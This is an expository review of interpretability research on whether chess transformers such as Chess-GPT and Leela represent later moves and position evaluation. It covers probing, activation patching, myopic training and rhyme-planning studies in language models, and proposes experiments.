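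The result was different on ordinary text, where a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training. A version that couldn't read earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the reduction in loss that comes from reading them. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what small language models carry forward, and that pre-caching becomes more important in larger ones.

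Chess-GPT is smaller than that GPT-2, but when models are trained on different kinds of data, their size doesn't reliably predict how much myopic training raises loss. In *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) trained tiny models on children's stories. Myopic training raised the models' loss from 2.53 to 3.29, a much larger gap than Wu and colleagues found.

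Rofin and colleagues also identify a third source, circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation learned for one token also runs at others, where it may have no use. They measured all the sources in a model trained on random Othello games, looking at squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. The model represents these squares better than chance, but less well than squares that do affect the next legal moves. Direct training on the next token had no detectable effect on how well the model represents them (95% interval −4.7 to 2.7), but pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) did. These squares are part of the current board, and random moves follow no plan, so the result shows only that a game-playing transformer can acquire information it doesn't immediately need.

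In Chess-GPT, breadcrumbs could easily look like a plan. At the full stop before a3, White could also play the follow-up, b4, immediately. The model therefore has to evaluate b4 as a candidate for the present move, and a probe for the follow-up might simply detect the model's second choice for that move. A probe for Black's reply has a similar problem. If Black threatens to take a queen, information about that capture helps to predict White's present move. When White overlooks the threat and Black takes the queen, a probe that detects the threat will seem to have predicted the reply.

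### Later words in language models

Work on ordinary language models shows that a later token can be read from a model's activations without evidence that the model uses it. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) took a single activation vector from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and tried to recover the tokens the model would write after the next one. Their best method inserted the vector into an unrelated prompt, tuned to bring out this information, and let the model continue. It recovered the second token ahead with over 48% accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only word-pair frequencies.

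Pal and colleagues' example is "Madison Square Garden is located in", followed by "New" and "York". Predicting "York" here is more like predicting f3 after N than predicting the opponent's reply, because the later token completes something the model is already writing. Accuracy also rose with the model's confidence in the next token, from 26% where it was least confident to 95% where it was most confident. Rofin and colleagues later tested whether pre-caching explains this kind of prediction in Google's Gemma 2. The features that most affected later outputs, relative to the next one, tended to contribute less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation.

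Rhyming couplets are a better parallel for a chess plan, because the rhyme at the end of a line constrains the words before it. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, one of Anthropic's models is given the line "The soldier marched into the night," and continues "Prepared to face the coming fight." The word "fight" is readable from the activations at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced its representation with that of "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the edit also changed the word before the rhyme. The chess equivalent would be replacing a planned b4 with another move and finding that the preparatory move a3 changed too.

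Smaller models mostly don't work this way. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters often identified a rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. In the 8B and 14B models, but not the 0.6B and 1.7B models, steering the rhyme features changed the words before the rhyme more than random sampling did.

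In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that linear probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three model families they tested, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. The other models used the rhyme word in the first line when generating the rhyme, and patching their activations at the line break had almost no effect. Chess-GPT could likewise work out each move afresh from its representation of the board.

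These results don't settle what a small chess model does, because how far ahead a model prepares also depends on the task. Ustaomeroglu et al. (2026), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained models on artificial grammars and on finding paths through graphs. With the grammars, the activations mainly carried information about the next few tokens. With path-finding, which is closer to chess, they also carried a comparatively large amount about later steps. A probe may therefore be able to read later moves from Chess-GPT's activations, but that alone would be poor evidence that the model uses them.

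### The missing experiment

The experiment needs only the existing models and a chess engine. As many games as Karvonen used for the board probes would be a sensible start. Dropping the first ten turns would remove most memorised openings, and the data should also exclude forced replies and recaptures on the same square. Follow-ups that the player can't yet make should be scored separately. In the knight fork described earlier, the knight goes from b5 to c7 and then takes a rook on a8. It can't reach a8 from b5 in one move, so a probe that predicts a8 isn't just detecting another candidate for the current move.

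The model can be probed mainly at the full stop before White's move, at every layer. The last character of the move is also useful. After the 3 in `a3`, the next character is almost always a space, so representing Black's reply would do little to help predict it. For each layer and each number of moves ahead, the probe can have the same form as Karvonen's board probes but choose among 64 destination squares. Black's reply and White's follow-up need separate probes. In Leela, the player's own later moves seem easier to read than the opponent's, according to *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025).

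The correct answer for the follow-up can come from three places, and each tests something different:

- The move actually played. In the example this is b4. A good score shows that the activations contain information about what people do, including habits that have nothing to do with a plan.
- The model's own continuation. One lets the model write on from the full stop many times and records its second move, which might most often be e4. Pal and colleagues used the model's own output in this way, and it is the best target for finding out what the model is preparing to do.
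- The engine's best line. Stockfish might prefer Bd2. If the activations predict Stockfish's line even where the player and the model both depart from it, the model represents better play than it produces. That would help explain why adding the skill vector improves its moves.

Positions where these targets differ are the most useful, since a probe can't then succeed at one by predicting another.

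The baseline is a probe given the board, the coming move, the ratings and the recent moves. When the test is on the model's own continuation, the coming move must be taken from that continuation. The baseline should also include the model's probabilities for all its current options, because of the runner-up problem. Razlighi and colleagues used a simpler version of this design on an image model and excluded squares that earlier moves in the line had used.

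The score should be the average log probability that the probe assigns to the correct square. If adding the activations raised that probability from 20% to 25% at every position, the gain would be log₂(0.25/0.20) ≈ 0.32 bits per position. A version of the two-board test described earlier could use pairs of positions with the same next move but different follow-ups.

If a gain survives, the next step is to edit the follow-up. At the full stop before a3, one would add

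u = W(e4) − W(b4)

where each W is the probe's direction for a follow-up to that square. One should first remove any part of u that changes the scores of e4 and b4 as present moves. Then there are two things to measure. The first is whether a3 becomes less likely, and by more than a quiet move such as h3 that does nothing for b4. For the second, one keeps `a3 Nf6 11.` in the text, edits only the earlier full stop, and sees whether b4 becomes less likely at turn 11. Equally large edits along directions for unrelated follow-ups would serve as a control.

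| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The activations add nothing to the baseline | This probe can't find the later move there, though the model may represent it elsewhere or in another form |
| The gain disappears when the baseline includes the model's present options | The probe was reading candidates for the present move |
| The gain survives, but the edit changes neither move | The later move is readable, with no sign that the model uses it |
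| b4 becomes less likely at turn 11, but a3 is unaffected | Later characters use information from the earlier full stop, but the model doesn't choose a3 because of it |
| a3 becomes less likely too | The model uses the follow-up to choose the present move, which is look-ahead |

Myopic training could then show where the information came from. It would take a lot of compute for a large language model, but Chess-GPT is small enough to retrain with little. If later moves could be decoded just as well from a myopic copy, breadcrumbs or circuit sharing would be enough to explain them without pre-caching. If later moves could no longer be decoded but the board still could, pre-caching would be the likely source. If the board could not be decoded either, the result would be ambiguous, because any model that represents the position incorrectly will have trouble with the moves that follow.

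## Does the model represent who is winning?

There is very little evidence on whether transcript-trained models represent who is winning. Gillin probed one for material balance, and another group mapped a model's activations and coloured the map by the chance of winning. No published study appears to have probed a frozen transcript-trained model for an engine's evaluation or the game's result. The question is relevant to search because a model that compares several lines of play needs some way to judge the positions they lead to.

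### Why a move predictor might estimate the score

People play differently when they are ahead. A player with an extra rook tends to exchange pieces, which leaves the opponent fewer chances to recover. The opponent avoids exchanges, looks for complications and eventually resigns. An estimate of who is ahead therefore helps predict moves. If the game records mark where each game ends, it also helps predict when the game will stop.

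Resignations are quite predictable. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a model called Allie that treats resigning as a possible move. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of those where the human played on. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026), players resigned in about 0.5% of positions. At that rate, about four in five of Allie's resignations would match a human's.

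Predicting a move is mostly a matter of comparing the legal moves with each other. If a model gives each legal move a score and applies the softmax function, adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A model can therefore favour recapturing a queen over every alternative without representing whether the recapturing side is winning. Estimating who is winning helps a model predict moves only where being ahead or behind changes which moves people prefer. This effect is probably small in most positions.

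### Material, evaluation and result

"Who is winning" can be measured in several ways, and a probe needs one of them as its target. Material is the total value of the pieces, usually with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. According to *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a centipawn score combines material with features such as king safety and piece activity, and is not a probability of winning. A static evaluation applies a formula or a small network to the current board. A searched evaluation applies it to possible later positions and works back to the current one, so it depends on future moves.

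These measures can differ widely in the middle of an exchange. After `5.e3 Qxd1+` in the running example, Black has just taken White's queen and White is about to take Black's:

| Measure | At the full stop in `6.` |
|---|---|
| Material | Black is 10 points ahead |
| Static evaluation | Black is far ahead |
| Searched evaluation | Black is roughly a pawn ahead, because White recaptures |
| Result | Depends on how both players continue |

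The result also depends on who is playing. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) converts centipawns to winning chances by grouping positions from human games according to their engine score and counting how often the player won. This conversion differs between rating levels. A small advantage that a master would turn into a win may make little difference in a game between beginners.

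### The evidence from frozen models

Gillin's probe for material is a ridge regression, a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It predicts the difference in material between the two sides, measured in pawns. Its average error is lowest around layer 4 of the 12-layer model and then rises. The probes for where the pieces stand follow the same pattern.

We would expect this result if the probe were only adding up the pieces. Material is a weighted sum of the contents of the squares, so a linear probe can recover it from any model that encodes the board linearly. The result is not evidence that the model separately represents who is ahead.

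Gillin describes the error as quite low, but reports no baseline. Players of similar strength often have nearly equal material, so a probe that always guessed zero could also have a low error. If material were equal in half the positions, differed by one pawn in a quarter, and differed by three pawns in the remaining quarter, that guess would be off by one pawn on average.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) plots the activations of the last hidden layer of ChessFormer, a model that is the same size as the larger Chess-GPT and also reads PGN one character at a time. (It is unrelated to *Chessformer*, a design that takes the board as input.) The plot uses t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near each other on a flat map, and colours each point by the winning probability that Stockfish calculated. *Transcendence* interprets the map as reflecting both the relative advantage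 in a position and the identity of the players.

The map is at best suggestive evidence that the model evaluates positions. The example boards contrast decided positions with openings, which a model could separate by move number alone. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues did not measure how accurately the winning probability can be recovered from the activations. ChessFormer's training records also end with the result, such as `1/2-1/2`, so the model had to learn to predict it, at least once the moves had ended. So even a clear separation of White's wins from Black's would not show that learning to predict moves alone produces an estimate of the score.

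### Models trained to predict the result

Allie estimates who is winning because its training requires it to. It is a transformer with 355 million parameters that reads the moves of a game, preceded by the players' ratings and the time limits. Three separate linear outputs read its last layer. They predict the next move, how long the human will think, and the result v, which is 1 if White wins, 0 for a draw and −1 if Black wins. For each move in 91 million games, training reduced the sum of three errors:

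loss = −log P(move) + (t̂ − t)² + (v̂ − v)²

Here t is the human's thinking time, and the hats mark Allie's predictions. The squared error for v is smallest when Allie predicts the average result, which is the chance that White wins minus the chance that Black wins. If White wins 60% of games from similar positions, draws 30% and loses 10%, the best prediction is 0.5.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues compared these predictions with Stockfish's evaluations after it had searched a million positions. Allie's predictions correlated with the final results about as well as Stockfish's evaluations did, and sometimes better. Both became more accurate as the games went on.

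This doesn't mean that Allie judges positions as well as Stockfish. Stockfish assumes strong play from both sides, while the results of human games depend on people's mistakes. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues suggest that Allie may sometimes predict results better because it receives the players' ratings. If White is rated 200 points higher, Allie could predict a value near 0.5 before the first move, when the position is almost level. *Matilda* (2026), which combines a human move predictor with an engine, uses separate symbols for a value learned from human games and an engine's value.

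Allie 2.0 is about 16 times larger, with 5.6 billion parameters, and also reads the clocks. Its developers say on the project's page, *Allie the Chess Bot*, that it performs significantly better and handles every time control. No paper appears to explain how they trained its value output. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026), who built a rival called Chessbook-1, graded models on games played after all their training data ended. Allie 2.0 got 99 out of 100 for predicting who wins, compared with 97 for Chessbook-1 and 80 for Maia-3. These grades are not percentages of games predicted correctly.

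Part of Maia-3's deficit may come from not having clock times as input. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, a model given clock times predicted the result correctly in 64.9% of cases, compared with 60.8% for a model without them. Much of the gap came from games where a player was short of time. Chess-GPT's transcripts contain only moves, so even a perfect representation of the position would leave many results unpredictable.

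Allie shows that a transformer can estimate who is winning from a list of moves and the players' ratings, and that a linear output can read this estimate from the model's internal representation. Allie is weaker evidence about what a model learns when it isn't trained to produce that estimate. Training it to predict the result changed the layers that all three outputs share, so this training could have created the representation even if it were useless for predicting moves. Fitting a probe to a frozen model can't create a representation in the model, because the model's weights don't change.

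One could separate the two explanations by training a copy of Allie only on moves, freezing it and then fitting the same linear value output. If the copy predicted results almost as well as the original, learning to predict moves would be enough to produce most of the information about who is winning. If it did much worse, most of Allie's ability to predict results would come from training on them.

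### How researchers probed AlphaZero for evaluation

McGrath and colleagues developed a method that would suit the missing experiment on transcript-trained models. They ran positions from human games through AlphaZero's network and trained a linear probe at each layer to predict the score that Stockfish 8 assigns. A penalty on the weights forced each probe to use only a small part of the layer's 16,384 activations. They measured the fit with

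r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average score)

A probe that always guesses the average has an r² of 0, and a perfect probe has an r² of 1. As a control, McGrath and colleagues also trained probes to predict random numbers, in addition to the raw-board comparison described earlier.

After 10 of the network's 20 layers, r² exceeded 0.75, meaning the probe's typical error was less than half that of always guessing the average. This held only once AlphaZero had trained for at least 64,000 steps. Early in training the fit was very poor, so the architecture and the probe alone can't explain the later score.

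AlphaZero is trained to predict the result of the game, so these probes also don't show that evaluation emerges without training for it. Their target is Stockfish's static score, which requires no look-ahead. Stockfish uses search to resolve exchanges, so its evaluation function doesn't need to anticipate them.

The probe's largest errors are more informative about look-ahead. McGrath and colleagues examined the worst 0.05% of their test positions, about 15 of 30,000. In 12 of these, White could take Black's queen and the probe favoured White more than Stockfish's static score did. The training labels did not reflect that capture, so the information probably came from AlphaZero's activations. The evidence is only a few positions, and a representation of the attack on the queen would be enough to explain it. Still, it suggests that AlphaZero's internal evaluation includes at least the next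 capture.

A network can represent its evaluation with separate features instead of a single smooth scale. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), a study of another board-input network, identifies one feature for positions the network evaluates as winning and another for positions it evaluates as losing. The winning feature has 89.9% precision but only 41.6% recall, while the losing feature has 83.1% precision and 77.7% recall. Both concern extreme values, above 0.8 or below −0.8, so even if Chess-GPT has similar features, they might provide little information about closer games.

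### What else could predict the score

Material is the most obvious confound. When McGrath and colleagues predicted AlphaZero's value output from simple chess concepts, material became important first, after about 16,000 training steps, followed by king safety and mobility. A probe that predicts an engine's evaluation from Chess-GPT's activations could also score well by counting pieces. The probe therefore has to beat a linear probe trained on the true board, which already includes the material count. Testing only positions with equal material would make the comparison stricter.

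A probe could predict the winner of a game from the players' skill, without any representation of the position's value, because Chess-GPT estimates skill from the moves and the stronger player usually wins. Choosing opponents with equal ratings reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since one of them may have played unusually well in that game and the model can detect that from the transcript. An engine's evaluation is a better target than the result, although the stronger player is also more likely to be ahead on the board.

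Positions late in the game are more often decided, so a probe that sorts positions into "decided" and "balanced" could gain a lot from the move number alone. A probe that predicts a signed score, positive for White and negative for Black, gains little from it, because the move number barely helps predict which side is winning.

Interventions are hard to design for evaluation too. Karvonen could test piece deletions by checking whether the resulting moves were legal. An evaluation summarises the whole position, so nobody can change it on a real board without changing something else. If an edit made Chess-GPT exchange more pieces, the edit might have changed the model's estimate of the score, or only its tendency to capture.

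### When material and evaluation disagree

For look-ahead, the useful positions are those where a tactic makes the material count misleading. Take the earlier fork, where White's knight goes from b5 to c7 and wins the rook on a8, and suppose that White is one pawn behind. Even if Black later traps the knight in the corner, White comes out a pawn ahead. Now vary the squares of White's knight and Black's bishop:

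| White knight | Black bishop | Knight fork on c7 |
|---|---|---|
| b5 | f8 | wins the rook |
| b5 | d8 | fails, because the bishop takes the knight |
| c3 | f8 | not available |
| c3 | d8 | not available |

Material is the same on all four boards. If s is the probe's predicted score for White, one can calculate

D = [s(b5, f8) − s(b5, d8)] − [s(c3, f8) − s(c3, d8)]

As with the four boards for pins, any weighted sum of the squares' contents gives a D of exactly zero. If D is consistently positive over many such sets, the model has combined the positions of the pieces in a way that reflects the fork. Since the model's input is a transcript, each board needs a plausible game leading to it, and these games should be similar in length and player strength.

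The probe may also learn to add up signals for forks and undefended pieces if its training positions include many tactics. A stricter test would train the probe only on quiet positions, where the static and searched evaluations nearly agree, and then try it on tactical ones. Any response to the fork would then have to come from how the model itself represents the score, as in AlphaZero's queen captures. A failure to respond would be hard to interpret, because the probe might have learned to do little more than count material.

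The model's prediction of the next move could also produce a positive D. If the model predicts Nc7+ only where the fork works, the probe may detect that prediction. Traps can help rule this out. Suppose White can take an undefended pawn in two similar positions, and the model gives the capture the same high probability in both, but in one of them the capture loses White's queen three plies later. White has a safe alternative in both, so the test should read the activations just after the capture, before Black replies. A lower score in the trap position would then reflect the danger to the queen, even though the model had predicted the capture.

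## What has been found in chess networks that are given the board?

Researchers have hardly tested whether transcript-trained models represent later moves, so the nearest evidence comes from networks that receive the board. The best evidence is from Leela Chess Zero, whose network can run without its usual search program. In difficult tactical positions, the network represents the player's follow-up move and uses it to choose the present move in a single forward pass. A transformer about as deep as the larger Chess-GPT can therefore do this, but whether Chess-GPT does remains unknown, because Leela has a different input, a different training target and much greater strength.

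The version of Leela that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. A slightly smaller version, playing without search, reached ratings above 2600 on Lichess. Leela keeps a separate vector of 768 numbers for each of the 64 squares, and attention moves information between squares in any direction. At the end, it computes each move's score from only two of these vectors, the one for the square the piece leaves and the one for the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that Leela also stores later moves in the vectors for the squares they involve.

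### Puzzles that need a follow-up

A network can choose many good moves by simple rules, so Jenner and colleagues looked for positions where such rules fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles whose solutions last at least three plies: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They then filtered them with the help of a much weaker network, which has only 390,000 parameters. A puzzle stayed in the set if it met three conditions:

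- The weak network gave each of the player's moves a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela gave each of the player's moves at least 50%.
- The weak network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%.

Using only puzzles that Leela solves ensures that there is a known line to look for. When Leela fails a puzzle, it could be representing any of many wrong lines. The condition on the reply matters because the right follow-up usually depends on what the opponent plays.

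In one of the puzzles, White's knight moves to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 and gives mate. Only about 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of the original set, passed the selection, so the results are little evidence of how often Leela uses look-ahead in ordinary games.

### Patching the follow-up's square

Jenner and colleagues used activation patching to find out which squares matter. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred altered boards by adding a pawn, removing a pawn, or moving another piece to an empty square. They kept alterations that cut Leela's probability for the solution to below 10% but hardly lowered the weak network's probability for it. They then chose the one that changed the weak network's output least. The alteration therefore spoils the tactic in a way that the weak network doesn't detect.

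They then ran Leela on the original board, but replaced one square's vector at one layer with the vector from the altered board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the right move, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a move with probability p. These are the average results at layer 10:

| Square patched | Drop in log odds | A move at 50% would fall to |
|---|---|---|
| Where the follow-up lands | 1.88 | 13% |
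| The most influential of 61 other squares | 0.55 | 37% |

The 61 squares exclude the altered square and the present move's landing square, which predictably have large effects. The altered square matters most in the early layers, because it is the only difference in the input. The present move's landing square matters most in the last layers, because Leela computes the move's score from it. In the layers between, the follow-up's landing square matters most (h4 in the example).

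The square where the opponent's reply lands had no comparable effect, even when it differed from the present move's square. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the present move look any worse.

Patching the square of the follow-up move also lowered Leela's estimate of the chance of winning, so the information there affects the evaluation as well as the choice of move. But patching alone doesn't show what that information is, and it could concern something about h4 other than a rook arriving there.

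### Attention heads that link the two moves

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each of Leela's 360 attention heads in turn. Patching head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) had a much larger effect than patching any other.

A head has one weight for every pair of squares (64 × 64 = 4,096), which sets how much information passes from one square to the other. In 29.8% of the puzzles, L12H12's largest weight carries information from the square where the follow-up lands to the square where the present move lands. Setting this weight to zero lowered the right move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

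L12H12 seems to specialise in sacrifices. In 83% of these puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the present move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. In the remaining 17%, removing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the one weight between the two moves.

Jenner and colleagues also tested whether Leela computes what the follow-up would achieve. They found 22 heads whose attention follows knight moves, 27 for bishop moves and 29 for rook moves. If the follow-up puts a rook on h4, the rook heads could carry information from h4 to the squares that the rook would attack. In puzzles with solutions longer than three plies, the researchers took the heads for the piece that moves in the follow-up and blocked them from carrying information from its landing square to any square except the one where it started. The log odds of the right move fell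 by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces or blocking a random square had little effect.

The effect depends on which piece makes the follow-up move, which is the best evidence that the information concerns a move by a particular piece. Chess-GPT can't have heads of this kind because its attention connects characters in the game record, not squares.

### Reading the follow-up

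Jenner and colleagues then trained a probe to find the follow-up's landing square. Let h(y) be the vector for square y after a given layer, and let t be the square where the present move lands. The probe gives each square y the score

score(y) = U h(y) · V h(t)

and a softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. U and V are trained matrices with 32 rows and 768 columns. An attention head computes its weights in the same way, and Jenner and colleagues chose this form because of what they had seen in L12H12.

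The probe was trained on 70% of the puzzles and tested on the rest. Applied after layer 12, it identified the right square two plies before the move 92% of the time. The same kind of probe reached 15% on a copy of Leela with random weights, and a random guess among 64 squares would be right 1.6% of the time.

The 92% figure applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have a predictable reply. The random copy is also a weak baseline, and Jenner and colleagues don't report the stricter one described earlier, a probe given the true board and the present move. The missing baseline is less serious for Leela, because the patching and attention results show that the network uses the information it stores on that square. A probe on Chess-GPT would initially lack such evidence.

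### Longer lines and rival moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz extended these tests to the fifth and seventh plies, the player's third and fourth moves in the line. Cruz sorted the puzzles by which squares the moves land on. In a 112 puzzle, the present move and the reply land on the same square and the follow-up lands on a different one. In a 123 puzzle, all three land on different squares.

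The effects depend heavily on this pattern. L12H12 is the most important head in puzzles with the pattern 112, but no head has a strong effect in those with the pattern 123. Patching the fifth ply's landing square has a large effect in 11223 puzzles, where the opponent captures on the follow-up's square and the player then moves somewhere else. The same patch has almost no effect in 11233 puzzles, where the player's third move captures the piece the opponent just moved. Similar patterns have similar effects wherever they occur in the line, which suggests that Leela reuses the same mechanism at different distances. A test on Chess-GPT should report these groups separately, since an average could hide an effect that occurs only after sacrifices.

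Probes predicted the opponent's replies with high accuracy, although patching the replies' squares had no clear effect. The player's fifth ply was easier to predict than the opponent's fourth. For the seventh ply, the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, and patching had a small effect. Cruz concludes that Leela processes information up to seven moves ahead, but the evidence for the seventh is much weaker than for the follow-up.

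Cruz also looked for positions where Leela splits its probability between two moves. Each move had to receive at least 30% and have a predictable continuation, and the two moves and their follow-ups had to land on four different squares. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles met these and the other conditions. Patching the landing square of one line's follow-up often raised the odds of the other line's first move.

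This suggests that Leela represents follow-ups to two candidate moves at once, but the rise doesn't show that it compares the two lines. The probabilities must add up to 1, so anything that lowers one move's score makes the other more likely, even if the network computes the two scores independently. The samples are also small, with 36 to 111 puzzles in each pattern that Cruz plots.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* gives a reason to think the computations are largely separate. It studies BT4, a newer Leela network, by replacing the attention and feed-forward parts with sparse versions made of features. For a given move, the researchers removed one feature at a time to find those that most affect the move's probability. They also tested how removing one of these features changes the others, and linked the features into what they call a reasoning pathway.

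The 100 most influential features for each of the top two moves in a position had an average overlap of 7%, or about 13 shared features out of the 187 distinct features in the two sets. The overlap was only 1.6% where the network strongly preferred one move. In deeper layers, the influential features were concentrated more on the squares where the move starts and ends.

The main case study concerns an immediate threat and involves no later moves. White can give mate by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen, supported by a bishop on d3, but BT4 gives this move a probability of only 28.8%. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. Copying its activity onto h7, which the rook doesn't defend, lowered the mate's probability to 9.3%. Removing a feature for White's own pawn on g2, which seems irrelevant to the mate, raised the probability to 90.6%. The paper also shows a pathway with the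 kind of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found, but one example doesn't establish how common this is.

### Solutions that the last layers drop

A network can also compute a good line and then play something else. In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) adapted the logit lens to Leela so that every layer could choose moves, and had the layers compete as separate players. Layer 11 was rated 1121, layer 12 1361, layer 13 1731, and the full network 2264. The steep rise begins at layer 12, where the attention head L12H12 carries information from the follow-up move back to the present one.

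Strength increased almost steadily with depth, but solutions to individual puzzles often appeared and then disappeared. In a later, retitled version of the paper, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the look-ahead tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where a middle layer ranks the solution first but the final output doesn't. Patching gave the same pattern as in solved puzzles. A probe identified the follow-up move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In many of these positions, Leela represented the winning line but chose another move.

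The later layers increasingly favour safe moves, while many puzzle solutions are sacrifices. Sandmann and colleagues pushed the activations at layer 13 in a direction that gives less weight to reducing the opponent's threats. This raised the share of ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4% and recovered 71.7% of the solutions in a separate set of forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions changed the solve rate much less.

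Leela isn't trained to behave this way. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training targets, and 93.1% of the search's visits went to the correct move.

Training could reward Chess-GPT for discarding a good move, since the model has to predict what weaker players choose. It might then represent a strong line in its middle layers and discard it before the output. That would fit the effect of the skill vector, but nobody has shown that it happens.

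### A stricter baseline, from a model that marks pictures

In November 2026, Razlighi and colleagues published probes for later moves, with the kind of baseline that the Leela work lacks. They fine-tuned an image-editing model on pictures of a million chess puzzles. Over 20 steps, the model refines random noise into a copy of the board with the best move marked in blue on the square the piece leaves and in red on the square where it lands. It never has to draw the resulting position, the reply or the follow-up.

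For each square, they averaged the model's activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers. A linear probe, the same for all squares, estimated whether the square was part of the opponent's reply, and another did this for the follow-up. They excluded squares that earlier moves in the line had used, because when the opponent recaptures on the same square, the probe could have succeeded by finding the coloured marks.

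They trained the probes on 20,000 puzzles and used another 1,834 to choose the layer and the refinement step. They tested the chosen probes once, on 3,679 puzzles. For comparison, they also gave the same kind of probe several other inputs, including a full description of the board as seen from each square, with or without the true present move, and the activations of the original image model before its chess training.

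The scores are average precision, in percent. A score is 100 if the probe ranks the move's two squares first and second, and 50 if it ranks them second and fourth.

| Input to the probe | Reply | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| Board | 32.1 | 38.0 |
| Board and present move | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Original image model | 39.2 | 39.0 |
| Fine-tuned image model | 47.8 | 47.1 |

The fine-tuned model beats the best baseline by about 7 points for the reply (95% interval 6.0 to 7.9) and about 6 for the follow-up (4.7 to 6.7). Its activations therefore contain information about later moves that a linear probe can't get from the board and the current move.

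That something could be information about pinned or attacked pieces rather than the later moves. A linear probe on the board can't combine several squares to detect a pin, as the four-board example showed, but the model's activations may already contain the result. This would help a probe predict a reply even if the activations didn't represent the reply. The baseline's scores are also close to the model's, so much of what looks like knowledge of the future can come from the present position.

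Razlighi and colleagues didn't edit these representations to see whether the chosen move changed, but they ran a causal test on a video model that draws the whole solution, including the replies and the board after each move. They forced the drawn reply to be either the best answer to the model's move or a weak one. The model's current move differed between the two conditions in only 0.8% of 1,000 puzzles, so the model hardly uses the drawn reply to choose its move.

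Learning to draw the continuation still helped the video model choose the present move. A model trained on whole solutions found the best move in 41.7% of puzzles, compared with 33.7% for one trained to draw only the present move and its result. Chess-GPT is also trained on every later move in a game, and this could similarly improve its choice of the present move even if it doesn't represent later moves when it chooses. The parallel is loose, because Chess-GPT predicts each move from the moves actually played so far, while the video model generates the whole line together.

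The video model's errors suggest that a study of Chess-GPT should also include positions where the model makes mistakes. When the video model got the current move right, the reply it drew was the opponent's best one in 51.4% of puzzles. When it got the move wrong, this fell to 28.6%, and the drawn reply often made the mistake appear to work. Jenner and colleagues examined only puzzles that Leela solves, so their tests couldn't detect such a bias.

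### Finding a later move without a square to look at

At each layer, Leela represents a position with 64 vectors of 768 numbers, one vector per square, for a total of 49,152 numbers. At the full stop before White's move, Chess-GPT has a single vector of 512 numbers, which holds the board, the players' skill and the prediction of the next character. Patching one square's vector in Leela replaces a sixty-fourth of the numbers at that layer. Patching the whole vector at Chess-GPT's full stop would replace the board, skill and prediction information all at once, so the output could change even if the model did not represent a follow-up.

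Leela's design also encourages it to store a move on that move's squares, because the output step reads the score from there. Chess-GPT's output step reads the next character from the whole vector, so nothing ties a later b4 to a particular place. If the model represents that move, it probably does so along some direction in the vector, which researchers would need a probe to find. Jenner and colleagues could patch Leela's squares before training any probe, but with Chess-GPT the probe has to come first, which makes its baselines much more important.

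Once probes have found directions for the 64 possible destinations of the follow-up, one can patch only the part of the vector that they read:

x′ = x + P(x* − x)

Here x comes from the original game, x* comes from an altered game, and P keeps only the component along the probes' directions, which span at most 64 of the 512 dimensions. The result needs to be checked with the controls described earlier for threats, including a comparison with patching the whole vector.

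Constructing the altered games is itself difficult. Leela originally received earlier positions as well as the current one, and Jenner and colleagues retrained it to work without them because altered histories would have been much harder to generate than altered boards. Chess-GPT receives only the history, so each altered position needs a legal game that leads to it, preferably with the same number of characters so that the two records line up. Some pairs are simple, such as `10.a3` and `10.h3`, which differ by one character, and only a3 prepares b4. But all later moves must remain legal and plausible in both games, and the change may also affect the model's estimate of the players' skill.

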